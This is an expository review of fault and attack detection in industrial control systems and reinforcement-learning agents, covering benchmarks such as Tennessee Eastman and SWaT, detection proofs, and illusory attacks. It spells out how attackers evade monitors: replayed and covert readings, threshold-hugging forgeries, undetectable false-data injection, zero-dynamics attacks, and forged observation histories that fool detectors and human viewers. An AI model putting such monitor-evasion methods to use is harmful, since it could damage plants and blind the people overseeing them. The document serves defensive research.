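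*OperAItor* (2026), a design in which an AI agent helps run a chemical plant, uses these statistics to decide when the agent should act. The monitor samples every 30 seconds and confirms a fault after three consecutive samples exceed a threshold, which delays the alert by at least a minute. In the benchmark's initial protocol, other alarms do not trigger a decision by themselves, so the agent would not respond to a fault that PCA missed.

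### Locating the fault

Engineers can identify a bad sensor by running a bank of observers. An observer is an algorithm, such as a Kalman filter, that estimates the state from a model and measurements. With three sensors, they can run three observers that each ignore a different sensor. If the second sensor fails, the two observers that use it show large residuals and the one that ignores it does not. This resembles a satellite receiver dropping each satellite in turn, except that the model supplies some of the redundancy. The method works only if the remaining sensors and the model still allow a check, and identifying two simultaneous failures requires observers that ignore pairs of sensors.

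A simpler method ranks sensors by how much each contributes to the alarm. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated plant in which the reactor's cooling water arrives at the wrong temperature. The cooling water's flow rate contributed most to the alarm. That points an engineer to the right part of the plant, but the flow reading was correct. The controller had changed the flow to compensate for the temperature.

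Newer methods train graph neural networks, which learn how strongly each sensor's reading relates to the others. These learned links may be a poor guide for tracing faults. A companion study, *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026), compared them with 22 known physical connections. Only 2 of the network's 50 strongest links matched a known connection, compared with 7 for simple correlation.

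### Results on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark

That simulated plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, which researchers have used to compare monitors since 1993. It has five main units, including a reactor and a condenser, and 52 measured or controlled variables. In the standard tests, a fault begins after 8 hours and continues for another 40, with samples every 3 minutes. Most of the faults are changes in the plant that its sensors measure accurately, so the benchmark tests how well a monitor can detect abnormal data more than how well it can detect false data.

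*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) compares eight neural-network methods on 21 faults. On average, the methods detect between 60% and 82% of faulty samples, with false alarm rates between 1% and 6%, but detection rates vary widely between faults.

| Fault | Samples detected, worst to best method |
|---|---|
| Loss of a feed | 99–100% |
| Slow drift in reaction speed | 94–96% |
| Step in condenser cooling-water temperature | 27–99.9% |
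| Undisclosed fault 19 | 13–68% |
| Sticking condenser cooling valve (fault 15) | 5–22% |
| Random changes in a feed's temperature (fault 9) | 2–17% |
| Step in the same feed's temperature (fault 3) | 3–18% |

The method with the best result for fault 3 also raised false alarms on 13% of samples before the fault began, so that result is weaker than it looks. Feedback control probably explains much of the difficulty of detection. If a controller quickly corrects a small disturbance, little evidence of it remains in the readings, though there may also be little harm to prevent.

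Recent evaluations generally report the share of samples detected rather than the time to alert, but the share puts an upper limit on the delay. The method with the highest average missed 4.2% of the 800 samples during the drift in reaction speed, or about 34 samples. At 3 minutes per sample, its first alarm came within roughly 100 minutes. For the lost feed, it missed at most one sample, so the delay was at most 3 minutes.

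Researchers can raise their averages by leaving out hard faults. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Ammar Khodja and colleagues report an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54 for faults 3, 9 and 15, which is close to chance. Dropping these three, as most studies do, raises their mean from 0.77 to 0.82. Their comparison of five detectors leaves out all three faults. Its abstract gives the best method a range of 80% to 100%, but its results table shows that method's accuracy at 65% to 70% on five of the remaining 17 faults.

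A fault may also be hard to detect only for a certain kind of monitor. The graph network barely beat chance at detecting a step change in the reactor's cooling-water temperature, which several methods in the eight-way comparison detected more than 98% of the time. The network subtracts each sensor's average over a window of readings, which may remove most of the evidence of a lasting step. PCA missed every fault in a test described in *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), where ten copies of the plant were monitored together and only one had a fault. Methods that allow for curved relationships between variables did better.

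### From simulations to real plants

Results on simulated data have not carried over well to real plants. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 methods on two pilot distillation plants. Average scores were far below what researchers usually report for Tennessee Eastman, and no method was consistently best.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, separated the effect of the plant from the effect of the fault by applying the same kinds of disturbance to Tennessee Eastman and to recordings from a real liquid-sodium test loop. Eleven detectors were limited to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds. The disturbances were moderate and stayed within each sensor's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would have missed them.

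At least one classical detector, such as PCA, flagged nearly every disturbed sample for six of seven disturbances on the simulator and seven of nine on the real loop. The clearest drop between the simulator and the real loop was for an artificial oscillation in flow, where the best detection rate fell from 100% to 6%. The two neural detectors did much worse on the real loop, where neither flagged more than 12% of disturbed samples for any disturbance. Because these are the best results in each family, an engineer who installed a single detector would probably see lower rates. The real loop also ran almost entirely at steady state, which favours simple methods.

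One detector in Blakely's study flagged sudden changes in a sensor's readings. It did no better than chance when the readings shifted by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stayed the same. A sensor stuck at a false value varied even less than a healthy one, so the detector rated it as less suspicious, while PCA caught it easily. A plant therefore gains more from two monitors that measure different things than from two similar ones.

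### How scoring inflates results on SWaT

Researchers have also published recordings of seven normal days and four days with 36 attacks at the SWaT plant. Studies usually report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attack samples detected). *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives scores of 0.93 to 0.98 for five neural networks. A review, *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), lists 0.88 for PCA on SWaT and 0.68 on WADI, a water-distribution test bed.

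These scores depend heavily on whether researchers count individual samples or whole attacks. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), the attacks form 35 continuous segments, one of which lasts 10 hours. In a sample-by-sample score, that segment counts as much as 60 attacks of 10 minutes each, so a detector could score well while missing many short attacks.

Point adjustment inflates scores further by counting every sample in an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. At one sample every 5 seconds, the 10-hour segment has 7,200 samples. A detector that flagged 0.1% of samples at random would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one in the segment, and would then receive credit for all 7,200. *PhaseNet++* (2026) does not use point adjustment and sets its threshold from normal data instead of tuning it on the attacks.

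SWaT's attack-free days also give detectors unusually good trusted data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminated the training data for eleven detectors and found that PCA was among the more stable.

### Replayed readings and secret signals

In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while interfering with the plant, as the Stuxnet worm did with centrifuges. In Blakely's tests, replay was the only disturbance that every kind of detector missed, with a detection rate of zero on both the simulator and the real loop. The replayed readings are genuine except for their timing, so they pass any test of whether they look normal.

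Adding a secret random signal, called a watermark, to the commands exposes a replay attack. The replayed recording contains the response to an old watermark, which makes the filter's residuals larger.

However, the added signal disturbs the plant all the time, not just during attacks. Suppose the tank's controller corrects half of the estimated deviation from the target level at each step. The table shows what happens as the watermark gets stronger, with one false alarm allowed per 10,000 readings. The delays come from the formula used in the earlier wheel-slip example.

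| Variance of watermark (mm²) | Normal variation in level (standard deviation, mm) | Residual variance during replay (mm²) | Approximate readings to detect replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 4 | Never |
| 1 | 2.2 | 6 | 195 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 8 | 60 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 12 | 20 |

A watermark with a variance of 2 makes the level vary about a third more. The monitor could cut the delay from 60 readings to about 31 by comparing the residuals with the secret signal itself. Whether the extra variation is acceptable depends on the plant. A storage tank can tolerate a few more millimetres, but a process that must hold a precise temperature may not tolerate any added variation.

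Watermarks do not stop every attacker. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows that an attacker who knows the plant's model and state can design undetectable attacks without knowing the watermark signal. In a covert attack, for example, the attacker subtracts only the effect of their own interference from the live readings. The watermark's effect remains, so the readings pass the monitor's check.

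### Staying below the threshold

An attacker may also forge readings that are only slightly wrong instead of replaying recorded ones. An attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold can keep each false reading just close enough to the prediction to avoid an alarm. Lowering the threshold does not catch this attacker, who then makes smaller changes.

Suppose an attacker tries to make the tank overflow by making the sensor read too low. Under the chi-squared test, each reading can be 6.6 mm below the prediction. The filter moves its estimate halfway towards the reading, so the estimated level falls another 3.3 mm behind the true level each time. Under CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold τ once, but after that each error must stay within δ, or 2.5 mm, so the gap grows by only 1.25 mm per reading. If the tank overflows when the gap reaches 300 mm, the attacker needs about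 90 readings under the chi-squared test and 240 under CUSUM. Neither test raises an alarm, but CUSUM leaves more time for something else to expose or interrupt the attack.

Detection rate can't be used to compare monitors against an attacker who stays undetected, because it is always zero. Urbina and colleagues instead measured how far such an attacker could push the plant per unit of time, and plotted this against the average time between false alarms. A better monitor allows less damage at the same rate of false alarms.

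They tried this on two parts of SWaT. In the first, the attacker forged high pH readings so that the plant kept adding acid. Water below pH 5 would damage the filters. With a linear model of the process, the attacker could push the pH below 5 undetected in less than 3 minutes. With a more detailed nonlinear model it took over 5 minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely. These settings were also impractical because they caused a false alarm about every two minutes or less.

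The second attack made a water tank's level appear to rise more slowly than it did. The controller closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to create a gap of 0.3 metres between the true level and the reading before the reading reached 0.8 metres. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, a test of single readings allowed a spill unless its threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes. This rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 8 hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms.

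The researchers also used network traffic from a working American water facility with more than 100 controllers. Without attacking the facility, they calculated how far an undetected attacker could have shifted its readings. CUSUM again allowed less deviation than a single-reading test. The deviation shrank further when they predicted a signal from both its own past and a closely correlated signal, provided that the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

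In simulations of a power grid, an attacker controlled equipment that affected the grid's frequency but did not tamper with the sensors. A controller that responded only to the current error let the attacker hold the frequency away from its target. One that also responded to accumulated error eventually brought the frequency back, although the temporary deviation could still be harmful. Responding to accumulated error did not help against forged sensor readings, because the controller then corrected towards a false value.

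These limits hold only if the attacker leaves some information uncorrupted. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can move the plant anywhere while keeping the residuals normal, which makes the attack exactly undetectable. Even when some sensors are uncorrupted, a limit on damage per minute limits total damage only if something ends the attack, such as an inspection or an independent overflow switch.

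Designers can also train a detector directly to limit damage. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) did this for navigation apps, which an attacker can mislead with false traffic reports. They trained a detector and an attacker against each other, scoring the detector on drivers' total travel time plus a penalty for each false alarm. It outperformed the baseline detectors in a simulation that assumes a correct alarm ends the attack at once, which is much easier to arrange in software than in a plant.

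An automatic response to an alarm can itself do harm in a plant. Urbina and colleagues describe a fallback in which the controller stops using the suspect sensors and relies on predictions from a model of the plant. Without new readings, errors in those predictions can build up, so designers must ensure that a false alarm cannot lead to an unsafe state.

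## Proofs about systems with a known model

Tests on a plant or simulator apply only to the monitors that someone has tried. Where engineers have a linear model of a system, they can prove that some corruptions would pass every possible monitor. These proofs all rely on the idea that an attack is undetectable if the corrupted readings are exactly those the system could have produced, without an attack, in some other state. Most of the proofs assume that both the attacker and the defender know the model perfectly. Each proof also depends on conditions that a designer can sometimes change, for example by adding a sensor.

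### False data injection

The operators of an electricity grid estimate its state from meters. The state here is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus (a junction in the grid), which together determine how power flows. A common simplified model is:

z = Hx + e

Here z contains the m meter readings, x the n unknown angles and e the random meter errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the angles. A computer calculates the best estimate of the angles, x̂ = Mz, where M = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW and W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large.

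Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, extended their 2009 conference paper of the same name, which introduced a way to defeat this test. The attacker chooses any list of errors c and adds Hc to the readings. Because MH is the identity matrix, the results are:

New estimate: M(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

New residual: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

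The estimate moves by c and the residual does not change, so lowering the alarm threshold does not help. Other tests of the same readings also fail, because a grid whose angles really were x + c would produce identical readings. Only outside knowledge about which angles are likely could raise suspicion.

An attacker may need to alter very few meters. In simulations of a test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually put a chosen error into one chosen angle by altering 10 meters. Each meter depends on only a few angles, so a false change in one angle affects only the meters nearby. Even fewer meters can be enough if the attacker does not mind which angles end up wrong. An ordinary computer found such an attack, using at most four meters, in about a tenth of a second. An attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable attack, whichever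 meters they are.

Operators can prevent this attack by protecting enough meters to determine every angle from those readings alone. Any nonzero c would then change at least one protected reading, so the attacker cannot inject Hc. The attacker also needs an up-to-date H, which changes whenever equipment fails or goes into maintenance, and utilities normally keep that information inside their control centres. Liu and colleagues expect attacks based on the linear model to have less effect on large grids, where the approximation is less accurate.

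### Detecting corruption and finding its source

Three thermometers in one room are a small example of the same model, where H is a column of three ones. Suppose the room is at 20 degrees, the thermometers have no noise, and an attacker adds 5 degrees to some of the readings.

| Corrupted | Readings (A, B, C) | Average | Residuals | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 20, 20 | 21.7 | 3.3, −1.7, −1.7 | 20 |
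| A and B | 25, 25, 20 | 23.3 | 1.7, 1.7, −3.3 | 25 |
| All three | 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 0, 0, 0 | 25 |

As in the earlier altitude example, shifting every reading raises no alarm. Shifting only A and B does, but a majority vote wrongly picks out C as the faulty thermometer. A better calculation would not help, because the readings would be the same whether the room is at 20 degrees and A and B are wrong, or it is at 25 degrees and C is wrong.

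With p noiseless sensors of one quantity, a monitor can therefore detect corruption as long as at least one sensor is uncorrupted. It can identify the corrupted sensors only if fewer than half are corrupted. This limit doesn't apply if one sensor is protected. If the designers know that nobody can tamper with C, they can trust C's reading and reject the other two.

### Sensors on a changing system

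Readings taken over time give a monitor more to check, because the state can change only in ways that the physics allows. On a standard grid model with 14 buses, an attacker can fool a test that checks each moment separately by altering four measurements. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) proves that, if there is no noise, a monitor that uses the grid's dynamics would always detect such an attack if it also had one exact measurement of a voltage angle or a generator's rotor angle.

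Readings over time can also reveal quantities that no sensor measures directly, as successive positions reveal speed. Engineers call a system observable if a run of correct readings determines its whole state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, define a system as s-sparse observable if it stays observable after the removal of any s sensors. Without noise, this property sets two thresholds:

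- A monitor can detect every harmful attack on up to s sensors if and only if the system is s-sparse observable.
- It can recover the true state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) explains where the factor of two comes from. Suppose two different states would produce different readings on only 2s sensors. If the system is in one state, an attacker can make half of those sensors read as they would in the other. The readings then fit both states equally well, each with s corrupted sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) develops the parallel with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect any 2s errors can correct any s.

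A system can be 2s-sparse observable only if it has more than 2s sensors, so the corrupted ones must again be fewer than half. Many systems tolerate even fewer corrupted sensors. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) simulates three discs joined in a row by springy shafts. Three sensors measure the angles of the discs, and two measure the twist between neighbouring discs. Two corrupted sensors would be fewer than half of the five, but the proofs guarantee identification of only one.

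Turning the whole assembly by 10 degrees changes the three angle readings but neither twist, so a monitor can't detect an attacker adding 10 degrees to all three readings. Adding 10 degrees to only the first two discs' readings triggers an alarm, but the readings also fit an assembly that really has turned by 10 degrees and has a faulty sensor on the last disc. A monitor that selects the explanation with the fewest corrupted sensors would identify the wrong sensor as corrupted.

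More sensors help if they are in the right places. A monitor could identify any two corrupted sensors if each outer disc had a second angle sensor, but still only one if both extra sensors were on the middle disc. This is because the outer discs can swing in opposite directions while the middle one stays still, and that motion would then show up on only four of the seven sensors.

Identification also takes more computation than detection. With 20 sensors, there are 15,504 ways to choose which five are corrupted. Lee and colleagues reduce the work by searching only when the sensors their program currently treats as uncorrupted stop agreeing. In their simulation, an attacker corrupted the first disc's angle sensor after two seconds, and the program kept tracking the true state. They also prove that, if the noise is bounded, the remaining error stays below a fixed multiple of that bound.

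The thresholds assume that the attacker controls the same set of sensors throughout and that commands reach the plant unaltered. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to an attacker who controls r actuators and s sensors. If any 2s sensors are removed, the rest must still determine the state, even when any 2r inputs are unknown.

### Attacks that leave the readings unchanged

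An attacker who controls an actuator may be able to do harm without touching a sensor. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved in 2012 that an attack on a noiseless linear system is undetectable exactly when it excites only the system's zero dynamics. These are motions of the state that an input can produce while every reading stays at zero. For a system sampled at regular intervals, such a motion satisfies two equations at every step k:

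x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·a(k)

0 = C·x(k) + D·a(k)

Here a is the attack, B describes its effect on the state, and D describes its direct effect on the sensors. In a linear system, the effects of separate inputs add up, so the attacker can add this motion to normal operation without changing any reading, and a watermark in the commands does not expose it.

The following plant has two state variables and one sensor, which measures x₁. Both variables are deviations from their normal values, and the superscript + means the value at the next step.

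x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂ + a

x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ − a

Without an attack, a is zero and any small deviation dies away. Now suppose that x₁ starts at zero, x₂ starts at 0.001, and the attacker always sets a = −x₂. The equations become:

x₁⁺ = 0 + x₂ − x₂ = 0

x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ + x₂ = 1.2x₂

The attack cancels the effect of x₂ on the sensor and makes x₂ itself grow by 20% at each step.

| Step | Sensor reading (x₁) | Hidden variable (x₂) |
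|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 0 | 56 |

The readings are identical to those of a plant at rest. If x₂ were a pressure or a temperature, it could reach a dangerous level before the sensor showed any change.

Some plants with zero dynamics are less vulnerable. If the attacker's input had half as much effect on x₂, so that x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ − 0.5a, the same attack would multiply x₂ by 0.7 at each step and fade away. Designers can calculate this growth factor before they build the plant. If it is above 1, adding a sensor on x₂ would expose the attack. Moving the only sensor from x₁ to x₂ would also expose it, because any nonzero a would change the readings, but the plant would then have no measurement of x₁.

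Information about the starting state can also help. If the operators know that x₂ started at 0.001, they expect a reading of 0.001 after one step, so a reading of zero reveals the attack. In *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015), Chen, Kar and Moura tested this on a noiseless model of a remotely piloted aircraft. The attacker controlled both actuators and two of the three sensors. A monitor given the aircraft's initial horizontal velocity raised an alarm at step 3, while one with no information about the starting state never did.

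Chen and colleagues also show that some attacks remain undetectable even if the defender knows the full starting state. One example is the covert attack from the section on process control, which requires control of an actuator and every sensor that would register its effect. To rule out this attack, the defender needs at least one sensor that responds to the actuator and that the attacker cannot reach.

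Knowing the starting state is less useful when the sensor is noisy. In the two-variable plant, an attacker can start from rest by setting a to −0.001 for one step, which makes x₂ equal to 0.001 and changes the next reading by −0.001. Setting a to −0.0005 then brings x₁ back to zero, and the attack can continue as before, with x₂ reaching 1.5 at step 44. If the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the one changed reading gives a total KL divergence of at most 0.005, however long the monitor runs. By the earlier delay formula, a monitor with one false alarm per 10,000 readings needs a total divergence of about 9.2 to detect an attack.

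### How much harm a hidden attacker can do in a noisy system

Bai and colleagues calculate the limits of stealth for noisy systems that have no zero dynamics of this kind. In their model, the attacker replaces the controller's commands but does not tamper with the sensors. They measure stealth by ε, the KL divergence per reading between the readings under attack and normal readings. If a monitor has a fixed chance of catching the attack, its false-alarm probability can shrink no faster than about e^(−εk), where k is the number of readings.

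The harm in this model is the error in the controller's estimate of what the sensors measure. For a single sensor that measures the state directly, the largest long-run error variance that an attacker can cause is:

normal error variance + (δ − 1) × normal residual variance

The number δ is the largest solution of δ = 2ε + 1 + ln δ. When ε is zero, δ is 1 and the attacker cannot do this kind of harm.

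The water tank from the section on process control has a normal error variance of 2 mm² and a residual variance of 4 mm². The table shows what an attacker who controls the tank's pump could achieve, with one false alarm allowed per 10,000 readings.

| ε per reading | Approximate readings to detect | Largest standard deviation of the error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 9,200 | 1.5 |
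| 0.01 | 920 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.0 |

In the middle rows of the table, an attacker who wants to stay hidden ten times as long has to give up about 70% of the extra error variance. An attack that stays hidden for 920 readings adds only about 0.3 mm to the typical error, which would hardly matter in a storage tank.

Bai and colleagues also show how an attacker can reach the limit. The attacker adds random variations to the commands, chosen so that the residuals still look like independent noise but with δ times the normal variance. This works if the commands can steer every measured output independently, as they can in the tank. Otherwise, the attacker may fall short of the limit.

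The bound does not cover variables that the sensors do not measure. It also does not cover the two-variable plant, because that plant's zero dynamics allow unlimited harm with almost no evidence. Finally, it assumes that sensor readings are not forged, which excludes the earlier overflow attack, in which the attacker forged the level reading.

A designer can lower the bound with a more accurate sensor. Halving the variance of the level sensor's noise would reduce the largest error at ε = 0.01 from 1.7 to 1.5 mm. Protecting the command channel could prevent the attack. The only live information the attacker needs for the optimal attack is the controller's intended command. Encryption would hide that command from the attacker, and authentication would let the pump reject replacement commands.

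## Proofs about forged observations in reinforcement learning

Engineers can rarely write accurate linear equations for a walking robot or a car in traffic, so the proofs in the previous section do not apply directly to such systems. Engineers may train these systems with reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on observations. If an attacker knows exactly how the agent's world behaves, and that world is random enough, forged observations can harm the agent and still pass every possible test of the observations. If the attacker knows the world less well than the agent does, the forgeries contain errors that the agent can eventually detect.

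### Forging a whole history

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. Suppose an attacker changes only the observations of an agent that has finished training. At each step, the attacker sees the true state and shows the agent a false one. The attacker wants to minimize the return, the total reward the agent collects.

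Many attacks limit how far each observation can move from the truth. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, point out that such attacks can still be easy to detect, because a forged object may jump in a way that the physics does not allow. An agent that knows how its world behaves can check three things:

1. Every observation is a possible state.
2. Each observation follows from the previous observation and action with the right probability.
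3. Older observations do not improve the prediction.

If all three hold, the observations have the same distribution as they would without an attack, but the true states and rewards may still differ.

Franzmeyer and colleagues define an ε-illusory attack as the solution to this problem:

minimize the agent's expected return, subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρ′) ≤ ε

Here ρ is the distribution of the agent's trajectories (its sequences of observations and actions) without an attack, and ρ′ is the distribution under attack. The limit ε applies to a whole trajectory, whereas the ε in the previous section applied to each reading. When the divergence is zero, the attack is called a perfect illusory attack, and no test of the trajectories can detect it.

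### An example with one step

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a one-step world. The agent starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and each state has its own correct action. The returns they report fit rewards of 2 for the correct action in A, 0.5 for the correct action in B and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the average return is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1.

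An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0. But the agent then sees A in two-thirds of rounds instead of one-third, so a monitor that counts observations would eventually detect the attack.

A perfect illusory attack shows each state as often as the agent would see it without an attack. Here, the attacker always shows B when the true state is A, and shows A half the time when the true state is B. The agent sees A in one-third of rounds, the same as without the attack. It acts correctly only when B is both true and shown, which happens in one-third of rounds and earns 0.5 each time, so the average return is 1/6.

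The attacker can also choose something in between. The table uses the earlier delay formula, with one false alarm allowed per 10,000 rounds.

| Share of rounds in which the agent sees A | Average return | KL divergence | Approximate rounds to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.17 | 0 | Never |
| 40% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 950 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 160 |
| 67% | 0 | 0.23 | 40 |

The perfect attack here removes five-sixths of the return without giving itself away, but removing the rest makes the attack detectable within about 40 rounds.

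However, the proof assumes that the agent does not check its rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that rewards are often rare or delayed and may reveal little about the current state. In the one-step world, accurate rewards would expose the attack, because an unattacked agent always earns something, while the perfect attack leaves it with nothing in two-thirds of rounds. The first zero would arrive after 1.5 rounds on average, but by then the agent would already have taken a wrong action. An attacker who could also forge the reward would remove this clue.

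### Hiding in the randomness of the world

The same idea works over many steps if the attacker can simulate the agent's world. CartPole is a standard test in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The cart and pole start in a slightly random position, and their later motion follows fixed physics. Franzmeyer and colleagues' perfect attack has three steps:

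1. The attacker shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting state. If the pole leans slightly left, the agent sees it lean slightly right.
2. The agent chooses an action, which moves the real cart.
3. The attacker simulates what that action would have done in the mirrored world, shows the result to the agent and repeats the process.

The pole is exactly as likely to start leaning left as leaning right, and everything after the start obeys the physics. The agent therefore sees itself balancing a pole while the real one falls.

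This attack would fail if the cart always started in the same known position, because the agent's actions would then determine every later state, and any false observation would contradict the agent's prediction. The attacker needs randomness, either in the start or in what happens afterwards, to make a false history plausible. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments do not allow a perfect illusory attack. One trustworthy reading of the starting state can help, as with the zero-dynamics attacks in the previous section. In CartPole, an uncorrupted reading of which way the pole leaned at the start would expose the mirror image.

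### Tests against detectors and people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on the simulations CartPole, Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In Pendulum, the agent has to hold a pendulum upright, and in HalfCheetah and Hopper it controls a running or hopping body. Their first detector was a small neural network that learned from clean data to predict the next observation. They set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 3%.

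They compared a conventional attack, a perfect illusory attack and a learned attack. The learned attack was trained to do harm while keeping the observations close to the normal physics. The conventional and learned attacks had the same limit on how much they could change the observations. The table gives the share of cases that the detector flagged, with the agent's average score in brackets.

| Simulation | No attack | Conventional attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
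|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.1% (500) | 99.7% (9) | 3.7% (9) | 3.1% (30) |
| Pendulum | 3.2% (−189) | 97.7% (−1,387) | 4.9% (−1,170) | 3.6% (−1,205) |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% (2,595) | 97.1% (−1,644) | 4.7% (−179) | 3.3% (6) |
| Hopper | 3.4% (958) | 95.6% (−762) | 3.5% (−158) | 3.2% (679) |

The detector flagged illusory attacks about as often as it raised false alarms. In CartPole, the learned attack did as much damage as the conventional one. In Hopper, the perfect attack reduced the score by less than a third, perhaps because the agent moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

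A later version of the paper used a stronger detector with a CUSUM rule and found the same pattern. But the proof covers only the perfect attacks. The learned attacks leave statistical traces, and the researchers adjusted the stealth of these attacks to suit the detector's sensitivity in each simulation. A more sensitive detector might catch them.

The researchers also showed ten graduate students a normal example of CartPole and Pendulum, then asked them whether each of a set of short videos showed the same system. The students rejected more than 80% of videos with conventional attacks, but only 32% of those with learned illusory attacks and 34% of normal videos, so they could not tell the illusory attacks from normal operation. This is weak evidence about human monitors, because the students had little practice and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long.

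In CartPole, protecting one sensor from the attacker helped only when that sensor measured the pole and the agent had been trained to cope with attacks. An agent with that training scored 182 out of 500 when the pole readings were protected, and 16 when only the cart readings were. An agent without it scored about 10 in either case.

All of these attacks relied on exact knowledge of the simulation's physics, which an attacker is unlikely to have for a real car or robot. The exact ε-illusory attack is also hard to compute, because each forged observation depends on the whole history before it. *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Jain, 2024) extended the exact method to two time steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues used an approximation for longer tasks.

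### Checking observations against expected reward

An attacker without this knowledge has to learn how the system behaves by watching it. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses an attacker who first eavesdrops and then intercepts the sensor readings. The attacker replaces them with simulated readings based on what they learned, while steering the real system towards disaster.

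The agent in their analysis has no model of its world to compare with the readings. It has only a Q-function, which many reinforcement-learning methods produce anyway. Q(x, u) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action u in state x and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each later reward. V(x) is the value of a state, meaning the highest Q(x, u) available there. A correct Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

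Q(x, u) = average of [r + γV(x′)]

In this equation, r is the immediate reward and x′ is the next state. The expected reward from now on should equal r plus the discounted value of x′.

The agent can therefore calculate a residual after each step, which Rani and Franceschetti call the Bellman deviation:

d = Q(x, u) − r − γV(x′)

A single deviation means little, because a good action can have an unlucky result. If the Q-function is correct, the deviations should average to zero over many repetitions of the same action in the same state. If the observed results are too good or too bad on average, they do not come from the environment the agent trained in.

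The detection algorithm works as follows:

1. After each step, it adds the deviation to a running total for that state and action.
2. It ignores combinations of state and action that have occurred too few times for a reliable average.
3. It divides each remaining total by the number of occurrences.
4. It raises an alarm if the largest average, ignoring its sign, exceeds (1 + γ)ε̄.

The error in the agent's Q-function is at most ε̄. Without an attack, Q(x, u) can therefore be wrong by at most ε̄ and γV(x′) by at most γε̄, so no average should exceed the threshold in the long run.

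Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner tries to dock with its charger and succeeds 80% of the time. Being docked has a value of 10, missing the dock has a value of 0, and there is no immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. An attacker who thinks docking succeeds 70% of the time will forge successes at that rate, so the forged observations will give an average of only 6.3, a deviation of 0.9. If ε̄ is 0.1, the threshold is 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the algorithm will eventually raise an alarm.

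### Knowing the world better than the forger

The attacker's mistakes shift the average deviation by a different amount for each combination of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest of these shifts the minimum value drift, Φ_min. Errors in the agent's Q-function could hide up to (1 + γ)ε̄ of this shift, and the remainder has to exceed the threshold, which is also (1 + γ)ε̄. Detection is therefore guaranteed in the long run if:

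Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄

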